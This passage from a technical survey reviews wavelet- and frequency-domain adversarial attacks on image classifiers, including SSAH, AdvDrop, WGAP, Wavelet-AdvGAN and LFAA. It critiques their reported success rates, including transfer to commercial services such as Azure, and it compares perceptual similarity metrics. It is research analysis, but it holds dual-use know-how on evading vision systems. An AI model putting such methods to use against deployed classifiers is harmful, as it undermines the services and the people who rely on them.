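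The penalty alone can't concentrate the changes at edges and textures, because it depends only on the changes and not on the picture. A faint chessboard pattern adds nothing to the penalty whether it lies on a feather or on a blank sky, where a person might notice it more easily. The changes gather at edges and textures only if the network's features respond more to fine changes there. This seems likely, since that is where fine detail carries information about the object.

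The penalty also depends on how a pattern lines up with the blocks. If the changes along each row repeat −2, −2, +2, +2 and each equal pair falls within one block, the block averages change by −2 and +2, and the full penalty applies. If the pattern shifts one pixel sideways, each row of every block contains one −2 and one +2, which cancel, so the penalty is zero.

SSAH has no fixed pixel budget in its standard form. The attacker replaces each pixel value x′ with r = arctanh(2x′ − 1) and adjusts r by gradient descent, which keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping. This avoids the leaks that clipping caused in WaveTransform. SSAH can still change the coarse band, however, if the improvement in feature loss is larger than the penalty.

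### Success rates and running time

SSAH fooled a ResNet-20 on 99.94% of CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on 98.01% of ImageNet images. Without the wavelet penalty, the rates were 99.96% and 98.56%, so the penalty reduced success only slightly. However, both networks were undefended and easy to fool, and PGD succeeded on 100% and 99.98% of images.

SSAH was slower than PGD because it took many more steps. On CIFAR-10, 150 steps of SSAH took 198 seconds, while ten steps of PGD took 37. On ImageNet, 200 steps of SSAH took 38,018 seconds, while ten steps of PGD took 3,451. The wavelet penalty accounts for little of SSAH's ImageNet time, since the feature attack took 35,414 seconds without it.

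The constraint lowers the attack's success rate more under some settings than others. With m = 0.4 on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the success rate from 82.02% to 60.98%. Luo and colleagues recommend m between 0 and 0.2 and λ between 0.1 and 1, where the results were fairly stable. Batch size hardly mattered, with success rates between 99.89% and 99.95% for batches of 32 to 10,000 images.

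### Transfer to other models

Since SSAH doesn't use labels, Luo and colleagues could make adversarial examples for ImageNet pictures using small networks trained only on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. With pixel changes limited to 10/255, these examples fooled two ImageNet classifiers on 16.9% to 19.1% of images. Random noise fooled them on 9.2% and 10.2%, and a single fixed pattern on 10.2% to 14.6%. The attack therefore transferred across both datasets and architectures, but its success rate was only seven to nine percentage points higher than that of noise.

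The SSAH paper also tested the attack on three commercial image-recognition services, without querying them during the attack. It used a ResNet-152 to alter 200 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 8/255, and then submitted them to the services. SSAH had a higher success rate than C&W on all three: 18.70% versus 13.82% on Microsoft Azure, 37.98% versus 21.71% on Tencent Cloud, and 36.63% versus 27.72% on Baidu AI Cloud.

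The percentages can't all be shares of 200 images, because those would be multiples of 0.5%. All the Azure figures fit whole numbers out of 123 and all the Baidu figures fit whole numbers out of 101, so Luo and colleagues probably counted only pictures that each service had labelled correctly before the attack. If so, SSAH fooled Azure on 23 pictures and the next-best attack fooled it on 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap at Tencent, about 49 to 28, is much less likely to be chance.

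All the attacks in this comparison were designed to make small or inconspicuous changes, so a stronger pixel attack might have transferred better. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on three other ImageNet networks. SSAH's examples fooled those networks on 12.7% to 20.4% of images, and PGD's on 36.0% to 41.4%. But PGD's perturbations had about three times the L2 norm of SSAH's, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

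### Removing detail with AdvDrop

SSAH can add any fine pattern that helps it. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, propose fooling the classifier by discarding detail that the picture already contains. Their attack borrows its machinery from JPEG compression:

1. Cut the image into 8×8 blocks and apply the DCT to each.
2. Round every coefficient to a multiple of a step size, taken from a table with one entry per frequency.
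3. Rebuild the image and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the table.
4. Adjust each step size by 1 in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat.

The attack rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 4 becomes 0 and a coefficient of 37 becomes 40. All step sizes start at 1, and a limit ε of 20, 60 or 100 caps how far they can rise. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Duan and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that steepens into a staircase as the attack proceeds.

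On 2,000 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the untargeted attack succeeded 98.55% of the time with ε = 20 and 100% with ε = 100. The targeted attack succeeded 97.20% and 99.95% of the time, respectively. At ε = 100, the attack discarded enough information to make the image files 36% smaller on average, whereas PGD made files larger.

AdvDrop can strengthen detail as well as weaken it, since rounding may raise a coefficient from 37 to 40. Its formula also allows changes to the coarse content. If the step size for a block's lowest frequency reaches 100, rounding can move that coefficient by up to 50, which brightens or darkens the whole block by about six brightness levels. Neighbouring blocks may shift in opposite directions. Li, He and colleagues saw an obvious grid in AdvDrop's perturbations and attributed it to the division into blocks.

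*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) argues that an attack that can only remove information can hardly increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Adding features of another class would avoid that limitation.

### Shrinking wavelet detail

*A Method for Adversarial Example Generation Using Wavelet Transformation* (Takahashi, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) replaces AdvDrop's blocks with a wavelet transform to get rid of the grid. The attack applies three levels of a Daubechies wavelet and gives every detail coefficient its own multiplier, which starts at 1. It leaves the coarse band unchanged (28×28 coefficients for a 224×224 image). At each step, the attack rebuilds the image, checks whether the classifier is wrong and, if not, updates the multipliers along the gradient of the loss. It accepts only updates that lower a multiplier, so it normally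 weakens detail.

In the second section's Haar example, the block has 10 and 8 above 6 and 4. Halving its three detail coefficients and rebuilding gives 8.5 and 7.5 above 6.5 and 5.5, which keeps the average at 7 but halves the contrast. Like the multiplicative rule at the end of the previous section, this rule can't change a flat block. It therefore guarantees that blank sky stays unchanged, which SSAH's penalty doesn't.

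In about half of the images, the attack by Takahashi and colleagues changed detail almost everywhere. In the others, which had simple backgrounds, the changes followed the outline of the object. The researchers suggest that the classifier focuses on the object in these images. But the same arithmetic may explain the pattern. The gradient with respect to a multiplier equals the coefficient times the gradient with respect to that coefficient, so it is close to zero wherever the image is smooth, whatever the classifier focuses on.

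For their main test, Takahashi and colleagues altered 2,500 ImageNet pictures that the network VGG19 had classified correctly, then tested them on the shallower VGG11. They compared their attack at several learning rates, which control how far the multipliers move at each step, with AdvDrop at ε = 100.

| Attack | VGG11 errors (%) | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 18.68 | 32.43 |
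| Wavelet, rate 0.015 | 21.64 | 43.16 |
| Wavelet, rate 0.020 | 22.48 | 41.25 |
| Wavelet, rate 0.025 | 23.88 | 39.68 |
| Wavelet, rate 0.030 | 26.24 | 38.46 |
| Wavelet, rate 0.035 | 27.80 | 37.30 |

The wavelet attack did better on both measures at every rate, and the sample images show no grid. The abstract reports a 9% improvement in attack accuracy and a ratio of about 43 decibels, but these figures come from different settings. The gain over AdvDrop was nine percentage points at 37 decibels and three at 43 decibels.

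The errors also overstate how well either attack transferred. Takahashi and colleagues chose pictures that VGG19 had classified correctly, but they don't report how many of the unaltered pictures VGG11 got wrong. If VGG11 got 12% wrong, for example, the weakest wavelet setting added fewer than ten percentage points to the error rate. VGG11 and VGG19 also belong to the same family of networks, which should make transfer easier. The paper doesn't report a success rate on VGG19 itself, so it is unclear how much removing wavelet detail reduces white-box success.

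### Later tests on other networks

Li, He and colleagues ran SSAH and AdvDrop on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures against four architectures, using the original code and default settings. The figures are white-box success rates in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin Transformer | VisionMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 95.7 |
| AdvDrop | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
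| SSAH | 99.7 | 84.6 | 96.3 | 49.8 |

SSAH matched its published results on ResNet-50 but failed on half of the pictures with VisionMamba, a recent design that processes an image as a sequence. VisionMamba may not be vulnerable to changes in fine detail. It may also give different pictures similar features, which would make the hinge loss reach zero and stop the attack too soon. For example, if s_far is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the weighted loss reaches zero when s_self is still about 0.67. If early stopping is the cause, a smaller m might restore much of the attack's success, but Li, He and colleagues kept the defaults.

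A more recent attack, *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), is sometimes grouped with SSAH because it also aims for inconspicuous changes, but it doesn't use wavelets. It runs ten existing pixel attacks, including FGSM, PGD and C&W, and feeds a weighted average of the resulting images into another round of the same attacks. It optimizes the weights by gradient descent on a loss that combines the classifier's confidence in the correct label with a measure of lost similarity to the original image.

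DASH averaged between about 97% and 99.8% success against adversarially trained networks, with and without extra filtering of the input. Much of this success depends on chaining attack stages. On one CIFAR-100 network, a single stage averaged 51.88% and two stages averaged 99.49%. Nafi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the second stage escaping poor local solutions. But most of the ten attacks can change each pixel by up to 7/255, and if that limit resets at each stage, two stages can change it by up to 14/255.

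The DASH paper mentions SSAH and AdvDrop only as related work and has no results for either. It does include C&W. After Nafi and colleagues tuned its settings, C&W beat several newer attacks designed for inconspicuous changes. Tests of a new constraint such as SSAH's should therefore compare it with C&W under both tuned and default settings.

### Is fine detail too fragile?

Compression, blurring and denoising remove fine detail first, so they may remove the perturbation. The attack may also fail on another network, which may not rely on the same details.

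Luo and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging earlier findings that low-frequency perturbations are especially effective against defended models. They argue that high-frequency attacks are still worthwhile because people notice them less and because they may help train networks to process images more as people do. They also report that SSAH still works after a reduction in bit depth, which rounds pixels to fewer brightness levels. But that defence doesn't specifically remove fine detail, so it hardly tests the objection.

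Pramanick and colleagues considered deleting the three detail bands as a defence, but rejected the idea because classifiers use those bands and would become less accurate on clean images. This objection doesn't rule out a denoiser that removes only part of the detail.

Duan and colleagues reply that a denoiser can take away an added pattern but can't easily restore texture that has been removed, an argument that applies only to attacks by removal. Tests by Li, He and colleagues partly support this. They passed adversarial examples through three purifiers, programs that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Average attack success fell from 96.8% to 39.1% for AdvDrop and from 99.7% to 21.5% for SSAH. Another attack in the same test, whose changes averaged well under half a brightness step, serves as a rough control. It still "succeeded" on 17.1% of examples after purification, so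 the purifiers themselves may have caused most of the errors that remained for SSAH.

SSAH's small perturbations don't fully explain this weakness. Li, He and colleagues' attack, AdvAD, builds its perturbation from many tiny steps without restricting it to any frequency band. On ResNet-50, its perturbations were less than half as long as SSAH's, yet they averaged 37.4% after purification. They also transferred slightly better to all three other networks. Li, He and colleagues suggest that AdvAD's changes are harder to remove because they are spread evenly over the image, whereas SSAH's are concentrated at edges and textures. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so these results can't be attributed to the frequency band alone.

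*IDATA* (2026) does the opposite of SSAH and perturbs only low frequencies, but in the compressed representation that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, uses while removing noise. The paper argues that high-frequency changes there quickly lose their meaning, waste the perturbation budget and transfer less well. That reasoning doesn't carry over directly to pixels, because one low-frequency number in such a representation can control fine texture in the finished picture.

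## Attacks that need no gradients from the target

WaveTransform and SSAH compute gradients through a network, and they work best when that network is the target. An attacker who can't read the target's parameters can instead hide a fixed second picture in the wavelet bands, or send altered images to the target and keep the changes that lower its confidence. The attacker can also train a separate network, called a generator, to produce perturbations that fool a surrogate model, and then use those perturbations on other models.

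### Hiding a second picture in the bands

Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another, such as a secret picture inside an ordinary photograph. In *Steganographic universal adversarial perturbations*, Ud Din, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) use it to attack classifiers by embedding the same secret picture in the transform coefficients of any image they want mislabeled.

The simplest way to blend two pictures is to add a fraction α of the secret picture's coefficients to the image's coefficients in chosen bands, then apply the inverse transform. For example, the Haar block from the second section has 10 and 8 above 6 and 4. If the secret picture has 200 and 40 above 40 and 200 in the same place, its block has LL = 240, HH = 160 and zeros in the other two bands. With α = 0.05 and only HH blended, the attacker adds 8 to the image's HH coefficient, and the image's block becomes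 14 and 4 above 2 and 8. Its average is still 7. Blending LL as well would brighten all four pixels by 6. An attacker who leaves out LL therefore copies the secret picture's edges and textures but not its light and dark areas.

Because the transform is linear, this rule adds the same pattern to every image, so the pattern is a universal perturbation. If the attacker also multiplies the image's coefficients by 1 − α, the blend weakens the original detail, so the perturbation differs from image to image.

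Ud Din and colleagues report fooling ratios of up to 89% on ImageNet across ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2. Anshumaan and colleagues report 84.77% for ResNet-50, but this includes images that the network already misclassified before the attack. If ResNet-50 had the same clean accuracy as in the WaveTransform tests (76.13%), the attack succeeded on at least 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly. That minimum assumes that the network had correctly classified all of the 15.23% of images whose labels did not change.

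Ud Din and colleagues describe the attack as needing no information about the target and no repeated steps, which is true once the attacker has a secret picture. But choosing the most effective picture requires either the target's labels or a surrogate model to test candidates on.

The wavelet step can help only through the choice of bands. Blending every band with the same α gives the same result as laying a faint copy of the secret picture over the pixels. A fair test of the wavelet step would compare a band-limited blend with a pixel overlay of the same L2 norm.

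*LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) reports a related experiment without wavelets. It used a blur filter to separate 1,000 ImageNet pictures into low and high frequencies, then replaced the high frequencies of each with those of a single photograph of a bull mastiff. Five networks mislabelled between 21.4% and 41.5% of the resulting pictures, but labelled only 0.3% to 6.1% as a bull mastiff. The first range may overstate the effect, because ordinary ImageNet networks misclassify about a quarter of clean pictures and it is unclear whether the count excludes those. Adding another picture's fine detail therefore doesn't reliably fool a classifier, and it rarely makes the classifier give the other picture's label. *Probabilistic Analysis of Targeted Attacks Using Transform-Domain Adversarial Examples* (Yahya, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the harder problem of making a classifier give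 a label the attacker has chosen.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021) uses the classifier's gradients to train a network that turns a secret picture into a single pattern. The pattern fools the classifier on most images and still lets a decoder recover the secret. With changes limited to 10/255, the patterns fooled five ImageNet networks on 85.0% to 95.8% of images. The training loss has one term for recovering the secret and another for fooling the classifier, so the result doesn't show that hiding a picture would fool a classifier by itself.

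### Searching with queries

SimBA, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only the target's confidence in the correct label. The attacker picks a direction q, a fixed pattern of length 1, and sends the target x + εq. If the confidence falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries x − εq, and drops the direction if that fails too. The directions are orthogonal and none is used twice, so one change never undoes another. After k accepted steps, the perturbation has an L2 length of ε√k (ignoring clipping).

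Each SimBA trial shows, to a linear approximation, the sign of one component of the gradient. A white-box attacker gets every component from a single backward pass through the network. The gradient for a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 components, and SimBA usually stops after a few hundred queries, so the order in which it tries directions matters a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues take their directions from wavelet packets. The attack works as follows:

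1. Split the image into eight bands and select three of them: aaa, daa and dad.
2. Query the target for its confidence in the correct label.
3. Pick one of the three bands at random, and within it n coefficients that the search hasn't used yet.
4. Add ε to all n coefficients, rebuild the image and query the target. If the confidence doesn't fall, try subtracting ε instead.
5. Keep any change that lowers the confidence, and adjust the probabilities of picking each band.
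6. Repeat from step 3 until the target's top label is wrong.

In the printed pseudocode, the search draws a new band and new coefficients before it tries the minus sign, so the two trials would be unrelated. According to the paper's text, the search discards coefficients only when neither direction helps, and the steps above follow the text. Here ε is a step size for coefficients, and the attack has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

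Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with five others on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the target had classified correctly. These are the results on DenseNet-121:

| Attack | Output it uses | Success (%) | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | label only | 100.0 | 9,077.00 | 5,700 |
| GeoDA | label only | 100.0 | 3,350.96 | 4,078 |
| N Attack | scores | 87.9 | 834.93 | 613 |
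| SimBA | scores | 98.6 | 508.02 | 341 |
| Square Attack | scores | 88.8 | 365.91 | 86 |
| Zhang and colleagues | scores | 99.5 | 380.58 | 183 |

The results on ResNet-50 were similar, with 99.2% success and a mean of 426.11 queries for the wavelet attack. Boundary Attack and GeoDA need thousands of queries largely because they use only the final label, which makes the problem harder.

Square Attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, is faster on easy images and worse on difficult ones. Its median query count is less than half that of the wavelet attack, but it fails on 11.2% of images. It is the better choice for an attacker limited to 100 queries per image, while the wavelet attack is better for one who needs to fool the classifier on nearly every image.

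The wavelet attack used 25% fewer queries than SimBA on average, but this overstates the advantage of wavelets because the attack's perturbations were about 2.7 times as long in L2. Larger steps save queries, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the loss were linear, steps r times as large would need 1/r as many queries and produce a perturbation √r times as long. SimBA could then match the length of the wavelet perturbations with steps about 7.5 times as large, and its mean would drop from 508 to about 70 queries. Real networks aren't linear, and steps that large would probably waste many queries, but SimBA would need only 25% fewer queries to match the wavelet attack.

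The test also compares wavelets with another frequency transform rather than with pixels. SimBA can use either single pixel values or DCT waves as directions, and Zhang and colleagues list it only as "SimBA", but the published norms suggest that they used DCT waves. SimBA's largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.05, and the L2 length of its changes averaged 4.59. Changing one value at a time would take thousands of accepted steps to reach that length, far more than the 508 queries it used.

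### The coarse band does most of the work

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence about the bands. Every number in its "all three" row matches their main result for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so the ablation probably used that network and dataset, not ImageNet.

| Bands searched | Success (%) | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 95.5 | 181.74 | 153 |
| daa | 63.7 | 263.20 | 251 |
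| dad | 82.2 | 219.00 | 192 |
| aaa and daa | 98.2 | 271.47 | 216 |
| aaa and dad | 98.7 | 216.16 | 166 |
| daa and dad | 90.7 | 264.38 | 198 |
| all three | 99.5 | 235.07 | 180 |

The lowest band, aaa, contributes most to the attack. Using aaa alone works better than using daa and dad together, even though those two give the search twice as many coefficients. Dropping aaa from the full set weakens the attack by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for daa and 1.3 for dad.

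Adding daa and dad to aaa lets the attack succeed on about 40 more images per thousand, but raises the median number of queries from 153 to 180. Those extra images, though difficult, are unlikely to move the median that far, so the finer bands seem to slow the attack on typical images too.

Those extra successes may come from having more coefficients to search, whatever their frequency. The search never reuses a coefficient, so it eventually exhausts a single band. In a 32×32 colour image, each of eight equal bands has 384 coefficients, and three bands have 1,152. Any additional band might have helped. Zhang and colleagues chose daa and dad because ordinary perturbations stood out there, and the ablation does not test the other five bands.

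The results also fit the third section's re-reading of the band labels, in which daa is the highest of the eight bands and dad the second-highest. On that reading, success falls steadily as frequency rises, from 95.5% to 82.2% to 63.7%. On the published reading, daa is the second-lowest band, and it would be odd for it to do so much worse than its neighbour aaa. Three results are too few to confirm the re-reading, but searching aaa together with aad, which would be the second-lowest band, could help test it.

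The attack also succeeded on 94.8% to 100% of images in its six tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. InceptionV3 was the easiest target: the attack needed a mean of 80 queries on CIFAR-10 and 59 on CIFAR-100. The attacker must always have access to the target's scores and must send it dozens or hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which the operator of an online service might notice.

### Generators that edit detail bands

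Training a generator moves the cost to before the attack. The attacker trains it once on a surrogate, and it then alters each new picture in a single pass, without queries. Santamaria-Pang, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations*, built a generator of this kind that works on wavelet coefficients. ("Time-scale" is another name for wavelet representations.)

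The WGAP attack splits the picture with a Daubechies wavelet of order 2 and leaves the coarse band unchanged. The generator takes the three detail bands of one level, for all three colours, and outputs replacements. The inverse transform then rebuilds the picture using these replacements. During training, the loss pushes the surrogate, Inception-v3, towards the label to which it gave the lowest probability for the original picture. If the change exceeds a budget, the loss adds a penalty based on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. The generator can therefore exceed the budget if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty.

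Santamaria-Pang and colleagues also trained a generator with the same loss but no wavelet transform, which serves as an ablation. The table shows fooling ratios in per cent on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 0.05. The second column is calculated assuming an orthogonal transform and ignoring padding at the borders.

| Generator | Share of coefficients it can change | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | With JPEG compression |
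|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wavelet | 100% | 84.4 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 10.7 |
| WGAP, level 1 (finest) | 75% | 91.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 79.2 |
| WGAP, level 2 | 19% | 81.1 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 69.1 |
| WGAP, level 3 | 5% | 34.2 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 30.7 |

Editing the finest bands added 6.7 to 8 percentage points on undefended networks. With JPEG compression, the gain was almost 70 points, which is surprising because compression normally removes fine detail first.

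Larger perturbations could explain part of both gains. WGAP's changes at level 1 had a relative L2 norm of 4.2%, compared with 3.3% for GAP, the earlier pixel-based generator it builds on. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues don't report this norm for the no-wavelet generator in the table, and a soft budget doesn't guarantee that its changes were the same size as WGAP's.

They conclude from the decline between level 1 and level 3 that fine detail matters most to the early layers of a network. But each deeper level also gives the generator only a quarter as many coefficients as the level before, so the decline could come from the lower frequencies or from the smaller number of coefficients. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in their DCT tests by comparing bands of equal size.

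WGAP fooled ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which were not used to train it, more often than its own surrogate. This is also curious, because perturbations that exploit a surrogate's peculiarities normally fool the surrogate more often than other models. The generator may have learned a heavy texture that makes most networks misclassify images. Random noise of the same size in the same bands would be a useful control.

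P-RGF, an attack that combines a surrogate's gradients with queries to the target, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures and VGG-16 on 97.7%. These rates are about the same as those of WGAP, which doesn't query the target. P-RGF's perturbations were a third as long as WGAP's, but it needed more than 350 queries per picture on average.

### Wavelet-AdvGAN and the "semi-white-box" setting

Bi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Wavelet Transform*, use wavelets to train a generator that outputs ordinary pixel perturbations. Their attack, Wavelet-AdvGAN, is a generative adversarial network, so the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish altered pictures from real ones. The generator has to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real and the target misclassifies, while satisfying a sub-band difference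 module that limits the changes.

The module applies the DWT to the original and the altered picture and measures the Wasserstein distance between them in each sub-band. This is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of values into another. The training loss combines the four distances, with a weight of 0.4 for LL and 0.2 for each detail band. (The pseudocode instead weights each band by its share of the total distance, so the band that changes most counts most.)

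Bi and colleagues' distance compares the values in a band but not their positions. Suppose two neighbouring Haar blocks have HL coefficients of 2 and −2, and the generator swaps them. Every pixel in both blocks changes by 2, but the band still contains the same values, so the distance is zero. The module therefore preserves the overall mix of coefficients in each band but lets the generator rearrange them. SSAH's penalty compares coarse images pixel by pixel, so it would penalize such a rearrangement in LL.

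Another module in the generator, the feature module, splits the generator's internal features with wavelets, processes them and uses the result to emphasise particular regions. The ablation tested the attack on five CIFAR-10 networks with each module removed in turn. Without the sub-band difference module, the success rate fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points. Bi and colleagues report an average drop of 3.68 points without the feature module, but their figures for the individual networks average about 2.1. Neither figure isolates the effect of the wavelets, because removing the module also removes its convolutions and its weighting of regions.

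Bi and colleagues call the setting "semi-white-box" and say the attacker needs the target's architecture and public training data, but not its parameters or gradients. This contradicts their algorithm, which computes the target's loss on the altered pictures at every training step and uses it to update the generator. In practice, this requires passing gradients back through the target. An attacker who knew only the architecture could train a copy of the target and use that instead, but the method would then be a transfer attack. The attack needs no gradients from the target only after training, when the generator runs alone.

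The main success rates, from 95.52% to 96.69% on networks trained with ordinary data augmentation, therefore come from a generator trained against the same network it attacks. AI-GAN, the best competing generator, averaged about 1.2 points less but did better on VGG16. Bi and colleagues report that the difference is significant, with t = 3.87. A paired test on the five published differences gives a t of about 1.6, which isn't significant, though their test may have used repeated runs.

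Success rates on networks that the generator didn't train against matter more for an attacker without access to the target. Averaged over all 20 pairings of a generator with such a network, Wavelet-AdvGAN succeeded on 87.5% of images, compared with 86.8% for AdvGAN, the pixel-based method it extends. The gap was wider when the networks had also had some adversarial training, with success rates of 70.8% and 64.9%.

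The comparison with gradient attacks is unreliable. Bi and colleagues allowed their generator to change a pixel value by up to 0.3, but limited PGD to 0.1 and FGSM to 16/255. Their PGD implementation also looks faulty. After 1,000 steps, it fooled a ResNet-50 without adversarial training on only 82.61% of images, whereas PGD fooled almost every image with a smaller perturbation limit in tests by Anshumaan and colleagues.

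They also claim that their perturbations are sparser, meaning that they alter fewer pixel values. Wavelet-AdvGAN alters 3,061 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture and AdvGAN alters 3,062, so neither is sparse in any useful sense.

### LFAA uses a blur, not a wavelet

LFAA, short for "low-frequency adversarial attack", often appears alongside wavelet attacks, but it separates frequencies with a Gaussian blur. Wang, Shi and Wang designed it for targeted attacks that transfer to other models. For an image x and a chosen label c, the attack computes:

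x_adv = clip(G(x, c) + W ∗ x)

Here W ∗ x is the image after a 17×17 blur, G is the generator, and clipping keeps every pixel value within 16/255 of the original. The blur removes some of the image's fine detail, and the generator adds texture that surrogates associate with the chosen label. At strong edges, clipping undoes much of the blur. For example, if a pixel of brightness 200 blurs to 150, clipping brings it back to at least 184.

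The attack's name is misleading because the perturbation contains many high frequencies, although the attack adds it to a low-frequency version of the picture.

The attacker needs a surrogate's gradients and a set of training pictures (10,000 in these tests), but nothing from the target. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and four possible target labels, LFAA made DenseNet-121 output the chosen label on 80.1% of pictures and VGG-19 on 66.6%. An iterative gradient attack with momentum succeeded on only 0.4% and 0.2%. LFAA was less effective against targets whose design was less similar to the surrogate's, such as Inception-ResNet-v2, which output the chosen label on 15.2% of pictures.

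With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the success rate against ResNet-50 also depended on the number of target labels, falling from 72.9% with four labels to 39.8% with 100.

The only ablation varies the size of the blur and doesn't include a version without blur. The closest available comparison is with C-GSP, an earlier attack that adds its perturbation to the original picture and whose generator architecture LFAA borrows. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, C-GSP averaged 31.4% on the other five networks, compared with 46.9% for LFAA. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, LFAA's average lead was only about three points, and it did worse than C-GSP against one of the five.

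In principle, a generator working on the unblurred picture could produce every image that LFAA produces with the blur, because the generator receives the original and the clipping limits are the same either way. If the blur helps, it does so by making good perturbations easier to learn. LFAA is sometimes mistaken for a wavelet attack. Replacing its blur with a Haar reconstruction from LL alone would make it one, and would show whether a wavelet helps more than the blur does.

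## Whether people can see the changes

The designers of these attacks usually call their changes imperceptible and support the claim with formulas that compare the altered picture with the original. Most of these formulas make little use of measurements of human vision, which show that how visible a change is depends on its frequency, its colour and the part of the picture it falls on.

### Frequency, colour and texture

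Vision researchers measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit into one degree of a viewer's field of vision. (A little finger at arm's length is about one degree wide.) Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the faintest contrast a person can detect. It peaks at a few cycles per degree and falls steeply above that, so people can see very fine stripes only if the contrast is much stronger.

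In *Visibility of Wavelet Quantization Noise*, Watson, Yang and colleagues (1997) measured how strong noise in a wavelet band had to be before people could detect it. They studied the noise created by image compression, where rounding the coefficients of one band adds a lattice of small wavelet patterns with random strengths. The detection threshold rose rapidly with frequency. It also rose from the low-pass band (LL) to horizontal and vertical detail (LH and HL), and again to diagonal detail (HH), so noise of a given strength is easiest to see in LL and hardest to see in HH.

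The bands where changes are easier to see also tend to be the better ones for fooling a classifier. In the WaveTransform paper, Anshumaan and colleagues attacked single bands on CIFAR-10 and found that LL worked best and HH worst. Moving the perturbation from LL to HH therefore makes it harder to see but less effective. This helps the attacker only if people tolerate enough extra noise in HH to make up for the lower success rate. The paper doesn't measure how much they tolerate.

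Visibility also depends on the picture's size and the viewer's distance. Watson and colleagues give the frequency of a wavelet at level λ as r · 2^(−λ), where r is the number of pixels per degree. An ordinary desktop monitor seen from half a metre has about 32 pixels per degree, so first-level detail is at 16 cycles per degree and third-level detail at 4. But if someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture eight times to make it legible, only four of its original pixels fit into a degree. Its first-level detail is then at 2 cycles per degree, where people see contrast well. The highest frequency in the classifier's input can therefore be quite a low frequency for the viewer. The usual image-quality scores don't account for viewing distance.

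Visibility also depends on colour. Watson and colleagues split images into brightness (Y) and two colour-difference channels (Cr and Cb), and found that visibility thresholds were lowest for Y, higher for Cr and highest for Cb. In the standard conversion, Y is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. Adding 8 to a pixel's green value therefore raises Y by about 4.7, while adding 8 to its blue value raises Y by only about 0.9. Both changes have the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

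The content of a picture can also hide noise, an effect vision researchers call masking. Faint noise that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in gravel. Winkler studied how visible noise is against structured backgrounds such as photographs, and describes an earlier comparison of masking models for wavelet compression artefacts as one of the first comparative studies of masking in natural images. Luo and colleagues rely on the same effect in SSAH, and illustrate it with a photograph in which changes are harder to see among dense bubbles than on the smooth background.

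The attack by Takahashi and colleagues follows masking more closely than the others described so far, because it changes strong detail most and leaves flat areas alone.

### What each measure counts

The L2 norm counts only the size of the changes, not their position, frequency or colour.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of two pictures. Nafi and colleagues give the formula as:

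SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance, σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two pictures, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1.

SSIM makes some allowance for masking. Suppose a window has variance s², and an attacker adds noise with variance n² that averages zero and is unrelated to the picture. The means then cancel, and the formula becomes:

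SSIM = (2s² + c₂) / (2s² + n² + c₂)

With brightness from 0 to 255, the constant c₂ in SSIM is usually about 58.5. Noise that moves each pixel 4 levels up or down then gives an SSIM of 0.79 on a flat patch, but 0.995 on a busy patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40.

SSIM is largely insensitive to frequency within a window, because rearranging the window's pixels in the same way in both pictures leaves the means, variances and covariance unchanged. By contrast, LF, which Luo and colleagues introduced with SSAH, measures only coarse changes and misses fine ones, because it rebuilds both pictures from their LL bands alone and takes the L2 norm of the difference.

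The following table shows these measures for changes to a flat 8×8 patch with a brightness of 100, treated as a single SSIM window. Each change moves every pixel by 4 brightness steps, the same unit used for the L2 and LF values.

| Change | L2 | LF | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels brighter | 32 | 32 | 0.999 |
| Left half brighter, right half darker | 32 | 32 | 0.79 |
| One-pixel chessboard | 32 | 0 | 0.79 |

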